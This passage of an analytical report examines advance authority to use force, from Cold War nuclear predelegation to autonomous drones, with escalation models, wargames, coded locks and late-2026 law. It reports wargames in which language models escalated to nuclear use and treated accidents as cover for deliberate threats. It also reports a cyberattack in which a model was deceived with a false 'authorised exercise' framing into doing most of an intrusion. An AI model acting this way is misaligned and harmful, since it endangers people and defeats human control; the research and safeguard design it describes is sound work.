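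Human approval on one side alone can also end the chain. Suppose the American side requires it and the Chinese side does not. Over two rounds, one response by each side, the figure is 0.48 × 1.2 = 0.58, so the chain still dies out. It averages 3.5 engagements if the Chinese side made the first mistake and 5.2 if the American side did. In the first case, the Americans would suffer about twice as many attacks as they carried out, which their commanders might not tolerate for long.

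Once the figure is above 1, the number of engagements depends heavily on speed. Suppose leaders need half an hour to find out what is happening and stop it. If each round takes ten minutes, there will be about five engagements on average by then. If each round takes one minute, the average will be about 1,400, or as many as the two sides have weapons for if that is fewer. With the human stop in place, the average stays below two at either speed.

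The calculation treats the 60 percent as fixed, which favors human control. Operators who have just lost friends may approve almost everything, and if they refuse less than one time in six, the chain can grow even with people in charge. They may also all be relying on the same false information, in which case they will all fail to refuse at the same time. On the other hand, units run out of missiles or are destroyed, so each round leaves fewer to respond, which limits the chain's growth.

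### How advance authority can slow a crisis

Advance authority can also give people a reason to wait. Defenders of Perimeter argued that a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait for proof of an attack, and a similar argument applies to a ship's captain. A captain who already has permission to defend the ship can let an unknown aircraft come closer, while one who needs permission and expects the radio to fail has a reason to ask early and to shoot while permission lasts.

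The argument works for people because they can choose to wait. The option of firing later does not delay a weapon that fires as soon as its conditions are met, unless someone has set it to wait. The grant might still calm the leaders who issued it.

Automation could also give leaders more time to decide. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that some scholars expect it to provide earlier and more accurate warning of attack. This is a good argument for automating sensors, but leaders cannot use the extra minutes if they have already delegated the decision.

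Local discretion can also keep trouble from spreading. Researchers who study "high reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few accidents, often cite aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that low-ranking crew cannot order a landing.

Delegation adds slack when it lets more people stop an attack and removes slack when it lets more people start one, a distinction that most arguments for delegation overlook. A military could, for example, let any operator on a network halt a drone but allow only a few to release it. But Dulac and colleagues warn that individuals who act alone in a tightly coupled system can cause accidents. A crew that switched off its ship's defences on its own initiative might leave a neighbouring ship exposed.

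The same researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can loosen a system's coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. In the worked example, spreading forces out so that each engagement reached two units instead of three would lower the figure from 1.2 to 0.8, even with no one approving engagements. But controllers direct all the aircraft in their airspace, whereas each side in a crisis controls only its own forces and may want to crowd the other.

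### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need contradictory kinds of control. Tightly coupled systems need central control because events move fast in a fixed order and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But when a system is also complex, small failures combine in unexpected ways that only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of, so it needs local control too. He doubted that any organisation could provide both at once, and found that most risky systems were too centralised.

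About two hours into the accident at Three Mile Island, someone who had just arrived realised what was wrong. Perrow writes that without this insight the whole core could have melted. The newcomer was at the plant, had not spent two hours believing the wrong explanation, and arrived in time to limit the damage.

Giving a human commander advance authority is one answer to the dilemma. It allows for local judgement but loses headquarters' wider view. Giving the same authority to an autonomous weapon leaves the judgement with headquarters, which set the weapon's rules, perhaps months earlier. The arrangement looks decentralised only because the weapon acts far away and without further approval. With the older systems, a navy gets a decision that headquarters made without current information, and there is no newcomer to question it.

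That describes Aegis and Patriot, which follow fixed rules that engineers can trace. Americans for Responsible Innovation contrasts them with newer systems that learn from examples, whose behaviour is harder to predict in unfamiliar conditions. A learned system might correctly identify a ferry that no rule mentioned, or classify it as a warship with high confidence.

Unlike older fire-control software, some current AI can reason about a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In one game Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and chose to de-escalate. That is close to the local judgement Perrow had in mind. In another game the same model recognised a dangerous spiral but chose an expanded nuclear campaign to avoid looking weak, so understanding the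 crisis was evidently not enough to make the model stop.

### RAND's 2020 wargame

The American research organisation RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). China faced the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where all of them had many autonomous weapons. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the moves.

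In the game, American and Japanese warships exercised near the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, and the Chinese side only watched. On its AI's advice, China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the blockade, and it failed. Chinese submarines then sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and China shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the game's first deaths. China launched a full-scale missile attack on both fleets, and declared victory when they withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

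RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The foundation's account gives more weight to a blockade that nobody on the other side understood and to how readily players chose to attack unmanned machines. It describes no case in which one automatic weapon directly triggered another, and the fully autonomous missile defences provoked nothing. The game is decent evidence that autonomous weapons can confuse an opponent, but weak evidence that advance grants trigger each other.

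It also complicates the claim that uncrewed forces add slack. Losing a machine is less serious than losing a crew, which should make retaliation less likely. But attacking a machine also feels less serious, so China attacked several, and the allies eventually responded by killing people.

The allies relied mainly on human decisions and uncrewed vehicles. They escalated less than China, which gave more decisions to AI, but they also lost the initiative. Commanders who read that result may worry more about losing than about escalating. However, the result comes from one game, which RAND calls exploratory, and different players might have responded to the lost aircraft with a diplomatic protest.

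*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) reports further experiments that RAND ran that year. RAND adapted a commercial board game to see how remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles would fight in company-sized battles. The results are useful for judging whether the vehicles would win, but they provide little evidence about escalation, because the game started with the battle already under way.

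### Language models as national leaders

More recent experiments replace the human players with AI. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated to some degree, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. It reports similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models.

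Payne's tournament is more useful here because it included accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical fault, a garbled message or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew that the action was an accident.

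Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised each choice to the top of the scale. An accident during a trade dispute would have done far less. Because the same fault becomes more dangerous as the two sides escalate, there is good reason to worry about grants that governments activate only in a crisis.

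The models sometimes treated their own accidents as an advantage instead of trying to limit the damage. In several games, Claude treated an accident as useful cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent might think both were part of a plan. GPT-5.2 likewise reasoned that an accident might make its behavior seem usefully unpredictable. These responses conflict with the critics' assumption that leaders who learn of a mistake will want to stop it.

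The models seldom backed down either. None chose any of the eight listed concessions, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as attacks, and after 18 percent of actual nuclear uses. These percentages cannot replace the 60 percent in the worked example, because the opponents that did not de-escalate include those that stayed at the same level.

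Deadlines seemed to increase escalation greatly. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. This fits the idea that time pressure makes a crisis more dangerous. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

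The design may also have encouraged escalation. Accidents made actions more aggressive, never less, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-run games lead to more nuclear use because they hide the human suffering. That would affect human players too, so it cannot explain why language models were more aggressive than national security experts facing the same crisis in a separate study that Payne cites.

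All of these models played governments or their advisers. The software on a drone classifies whether a shape is a landing ship, without reasoning about reputation. The experiments therefore bear on a leader who lets AI decide how to respond to an attack, and only indirectly on a captain who sets missile defences to automatic.

They also lack the comparison that would test the critics' argument, in which the same crisis is played many times and half the players hold advance grants while the other half must ask for permission. An article in War on the Rocks calls such games "analytic", meaning that designers control the variables and run enough games for statistical analysis. Even a good analytic game could measure only how players respond to a false alarm. Engineers would have to estimate how often real sensors would produce one, and the answer would depend on the enemy.

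### Tight coupling as a threat

A government may want its opponent to believe that nobody can stop its weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this works by asking British members of Parliament and two samples of the public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents read different versions of a Russian threat against countries that helped Estonia. Some versions were vague, some were explicitly nuclear, and some involved a launch by an automated system.

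Explicit nuclear threats were more believable than vague ones. Automation seemed to make them even more believable, or more effective, though the researchers call that evidence "somewhat inconsistent". This would be because a computer carries out a threat even if nuclear war is irrational, so a leader who hands over the decision can no longer back down.

If leaders believe this, some will see the loss of slack as an advantage. But automation could backfire, because automated threats made the public keener on military spending than vague ones did. The public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely. The researchers found no such difference among the MPs, but the House of Commons has only 650 members, so the sample may have been too small to show one.

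## How a grant can be limited, recalled or ended

A government can stop its weapons from being fired by controlling the holder's permission to fire or the holder's physical ability to do so. It can change the permission with one message, but only if the holder receives and obeys it. Removing the physical ability works even on an officer who has misread his orders, but it takes years of engineering and can also stop an officer who ought to fire.

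### Coded locks

The best-known device for controlling the ability to use a nuclear weapon is the permissive action link, a lock in or attached to the weapon that stops anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, describes several related devices. Crews of American land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers all need a code sent from outside after the president authorises an attack. Some weapons destroy their own critical parts if they detect tampering, and some have warheads that a person can disable by hand.

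A coded lock on a weapon cannot restrain a commander who needs the code to use his advance authority. The government can take back that authority by changing the code, whether or not the commander agrees, provided technicians can reach the weapons.

The Navy's missile submarines got such a control very late. In 1992 a commission on preventing accidental and unauthorised launches recommended a device that would make a launch depend on a message from outside the submarine. The Department of Defense (1995) planned to complete the device for Trident missiles in 1997, which would give every American nuclear weapon some kind of coded control. The system was fully working by 1 October 1997. Until then, Knight-Boyle points out, crews that had lost contact with the national leadership still had the technical ability to launch.

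The Navy had some grounds for its position. An enemy is unlikely to capture a weapon inside a submerged submarine, and it is hard to send a code to the submarine by radio. Launching also required several keys and much of the crew, so a captain could hardly have done it alone.

Permission to use a weapon does not always match the ability to use it. Knight-Boyle cites evidence that the head of NORAD kept advance authority to use low-yield nuclear weapons in defence of American or Canadian territory until 1992, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. But the United States had retired its last nuclear anti-aircraft weapons in 1986, so for about six years this authority apparently covered weapons that no longer existed. During the same period, submarine crews were able to launch their missiles but had no known permission to do so. An official who reviewed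 only the written orders would have found NORAD's obsolete authority and missed the submarine crews' ability to launch.

Britain still relies on its submarine crews. According to the UK Defence Journal, a commander can launch Trident missiles with the crew's support and no code from higher command. Each prime minister leaves a sealed letter on board with instructions in case an attack destroys the British government, and the letter would be useless if the missiles needed a code from London.

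### The Nike-Hercules warheads

Anyone who writes a limit into a grant assumes that the holder has some permitted way of doing the job. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American commanders feared that Soviet Il-28 bombers based in Cuba would attack the south-eastern United States, where the Army had no anti-aircraft missiles. On 24 October General John Gerhart, the head of NORAD, ordered a battalion with Nike-Hercules missiles to move from Texas to the Miami area. The Atlantic commander's war plan allowed only conventional explosives around Florida.

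Gerhart objected in a cable that the National Security Archive has published. He thought it "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability" if bombers came from Cuba, and he asked whether the plan overrode his advance nuclear authority. He pointed out that in most places Nike-Hercules units had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs replied that air defence around Florida would be non-nuclear, but allowed an exception if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack.

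The next day Lieutenant General Theodore Parker, posted to the Chiefs' war room, asked his staff whether it was "a fact" that sites across the country had few conventional warheads. They largely confirmed it, finding two at each of 34 sites, or 68 in all. The battalion going to Florida alone had 72 missiles, all conventional.

The limit in Florida was secure because the battalion had brought only non-nuclear warheads. It could not have fired a nuclear missile even if Gerhart had won the argument, and the Chiefs' exception made no difference to what the battalion could do.

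The same limit would probably have failed elsewhere. A battery with two conventional missiles would have used them on the first bombers. Its officers would then have had to either let the remaining bombers through to an American city or fire the battery's nuclear missiles, which standing instructions had allowed since 1956. At least some officers would probably have fired. Senior officials discovered the shortage of conventional missiles only in the middle of the crisis.

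An autonomous weapon could have the same problem. For example, an uncrewed ship armed only with missiles could not carry out an order to fire warning shots before attacking.

### Five ways to end a grant

Ending a grant is hardest when nobody can speak to the holder, which is often the situation the grant was written for.

| What ends the grant | Does it work while the holder is out of reach? | Main weakness |
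|---|---|---|
| Contact returns | No | A brief return of contact may leave it unclear who is in charge |
| A fixed time passes | Yes | It may run out while the need remains |
| A recall message | No | An enemy can jam it or try to fake it |
| Periodic review | No, it affects only later orders | Officials can put it off |
| Formal withdrawal | Not until the news arrives | Old copies and old beliefs survive |

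The rule that restored contact ends the authority, which Eisenhower used, is simple, but if contact never returns, the authority never ends.

A grant can be set to expire at a fixed time, which requires only a clock. A headquarters could, for example, give a patrol authority for six hours and renew it by radio, so the authority would end if no renewal arrived. This suits a drone searching a strait much better than it suits nuclear retaliation, because an enemy who had destroyed Washington would only have to wait for the authority to expire. Expiry also depends on the clock being right. If a drone takes the time from satellite navigation, an opponent who can fake those signals might be able to extend its authority or cut it short.

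A grant can also expire when the leader changes. A new British prime minister writes new letters for the submarines, and officials destroy the old ones unopened. A submarine already on patrol presumably keeps its old letter until it returns.

Recall depends on how long the weapon takes to arrive. The Atlantic commander had to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled, and those crews might have had hours to hear the message, but nobody could recall a ballistic missile. The Strategic Air Command's alert bombers had a safer default. They were to turn back unless they received a further order, so if the radio failed they would go home, while a crew waiting for a recall would attack.

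Review is a slow way to limit a grant. Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961, in a memo titled "Policies previously approved in NSC which need review", but President Johnson's advisers did not remove the most dangerous instructions until October 1968. Even an earlier review might have failed, because the officials who revise a grant usually want what it provides.

General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the retreat from predelegation came from a gradual recognition that "the risks outweighed the benefits." Knight-Boyle adds that better warning and communications helped make the retreat possible. If that is right, an army that depends on drones that can attack despite jamming will probably not withdraw their advance permission to attack until it has radio links that survive jamming, even if its reviewers recommend doing so sooner.

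Formal withdrawal might never have reached Ellsberg's major at Kunsan, who may not have had a document to give back.

### When the holder is software

An officer gets permission to use force from an order and the ability to use it from a weapon and perhaps a code, so superiors can remove either one and leave the other. In an autonomous weapon, permission and ability may both be code in the same program. An update can then delete a permission completely, whereas a person might go on believing that a withdrawn permission still holds. But a single fault or intruder can also unlock the weapon and authorise the attack at the same time.

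Nuclear engineers deliberately design warheads to need an input that the weapon doesn't hold. According to the Department of Defense handbook, modern warheads have two special switches in the firing system. One opens only on a pattern of pulses that shows human intent, and that pattern "cannot be stored in the weapon", so a person has to enter it. The other responds to the right flight path, which the weapon can sense for itself. The switches are meant to stop lightning or a plane crash from setting off the bomb, not to restrain officers, but the principle of withholding a required input is useful more widely. A drone that searches for targets alone lacks this safeguard after launch, because it carries everything it needs to attack.

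Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a way to restore the gap in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Just before each action, a separate mechanism, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI cannot control, would check that the action was authorised. For a high-stakes action, the weapon would pause for a fixed time and cancel the action if authorisation did not arrive. The weapon could move or collect sensor data on its own, but a person would have to approve a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

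Oktenli wants the check placed outside the AI because of a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers falsely described the task to a model as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then did most of the work of an intrusion against about thirty organisations. Its own safeguards failed because they depended on how it interpreted the task.

An external check would work well for facts it can establish for itself, such as the time, the weapon's position or whether a valid code has arrived. It would be much worse at telling a ferry from a landing ship, because it would need its own sensors and recognition program or else have to rely on the classification it was supposed to be checking. The article also acknowledges that approving actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from the whole sequence.

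Giving up authority by default is also a poor rule for a ship with a missile thirty seconds away. Oktenli would vary the rule with the stakes, but shooting down an apparent missile is urgent, and it is irreversible if the target turns out to be an airliner. The ship's captain would need permission already in force, which is again an advance grant.

### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

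Oktenli's second article for the Modern War Institute, in August 2026, considers a loitering munition that loses its data link and satellite navigation. Its software rightly stops it from attacking. Then the link flickers back, or one clean position update arrives. If the software restores full permission as soon as a reading crosses the threshold, the weapon may switch repeatedly between "attack" and "do not attack", which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

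The proposed rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately." This is a form of what engineers call hysteresis, a gap between the point at which a system switches and the point at which it switches back. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that the boiler does not keep starting and stopping at 20. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which is about office software rather than weapons, explains that a system that switches too quickly between settings can become unstable even if each setting is stable by itself.

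An example shows what a stricter test for recovery gains and costs. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a drone checks its evidence once a second, and one bad check ends its permission to attack. Permission returns only after a set number of clean checks in a row. If *p* is the chance that a check is clean, *n* is the number required, and the checks are independent, then:

share of time with permission = pⁿ

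With working sensors, 95 percent of checks are clean. Under jamming, 30 percent still look clean by luck.

| Clean checks required in a row | Working sensors: share of time with permission | Under jamming: how often permission returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | About 13 times a minute |
| 5 | 77% | About once in 10 minutes |
| 10 | 60% | About once in 3 days |
| 60 | 5% | Practically never |

If one clean check is enough to restore permission to attack, the jammed drone keeps regaining it for a second or two at a time. Requiring ten clean checks nearly eliminates this, but a drone with working sensors then spends 40 percent of its time unable to attack. Requiring sixty makes a drone with working sensors almost useless. A designer could improve the trade-off by ignoring a single bad check, but then the permission would no longer contract as soon as a check fails.

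The calculation also treats clean readings as random, but an opponent can produce them by turning the jammer off for ten seconds, perhaps when a decoy or a neutral ship is in front of the drone. Waiting longer protects much less well against an opponent who controls the noise than against random noise. Oktenli recognises this danger and suggests requiring confirmation from an independent source or fresh input from an operator. The operator's approval is harder to fake, but it needs a working link.

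Oktenli would have designers state what evidence each action requires and how the weapon regains a permission it has lost. The proposal does not set one number for every weapon, because a ship facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition circling near civilians. Each permission would also be tied to the particular evidence behind it. If a drone has approval to attack a ship, loses sight of the ship behind an island and finds a ship on the other side, the old approval should not carry over. Testers would try to trick the weapon into regaining a permission too early, and would record its permissions throughout the attack as well as whether it recognised the target.

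One objection is that an enemy could jam continuously to create a safe area. Oktenli replies that a weapon without permission to attack can still navigate, watch, relay data or follow a target, and that it might keep permission for some targets if several independent sensors on board agree. This is a reasonable answer for a reconnaissance drone, but it is less convincing for the defence of Taiwan, where weapons that could only watch landing ships would not stop them, and a commander would be tempted to allow many exceptions.

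Unlike the Atlantic commander, who could gain authority under predelegation when he lost contact, a weapon built on Oktenli's principle could only lose it. Neither article reports a trial, so neither shows how well this rule would work in combat.

### Laws and promises in late 2026

Under American nuclear policy, only the president can order nuclear use, and the 2024 guidance reaffirmed this, according to Knight-Boyle. This does not clearly ban predelegation, because the National Security Council had adopted the same principle in 1948, and Eisenhower later used his authority under it to authorise commanders in advance.

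Promises of human control over nuclear weapons do not rule out advance authority to use them. The United States, Britain and France made such a promise in 2022, and in November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements without enforcement. They count against a weapon that launches on sensor data alone, but they would allow an advance grant to a general, because a general is human. A Perimeter crew that was free to refuse would also satisfy them.

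American legislation leaves much the same gap. The defence act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and to set up senior oversight, according to the June article for the Modern War Institute. These requirements concern which models the Pentagon uses and have little to do with what a commander may authorise them to do.

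The Senate committee's draft from June 2026 would go further by banning autonomy in nuclear launch decisions, which would rule out an advance grant to a machine. It would also require a way to stop conventional autonomous weapons. Depending on the final wording, that requirement could cover a drone with permission to attack while out of contact. Neither provision would affect advance authority held by a person. Directive 3000.09 already requires limits of time and area for autonomous weapons, and the time limit amounts to an expiry date, but the Pentagon can change its own directive.

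No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva for a review conference. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a page by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one. But *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate such an agreement.

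Countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons did not agree to start negotiating legally binding rules. They agreed instead that an expert group would keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether those rules should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

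Rules requiring human control would limit an advance grant if they required a person to approve each attack. An army could not then authorise a drone to choose its own targets after it loses contact. But if the rules let a person exercise control by setting limits beforehand, as British policy does, the grant itself could count as human control.
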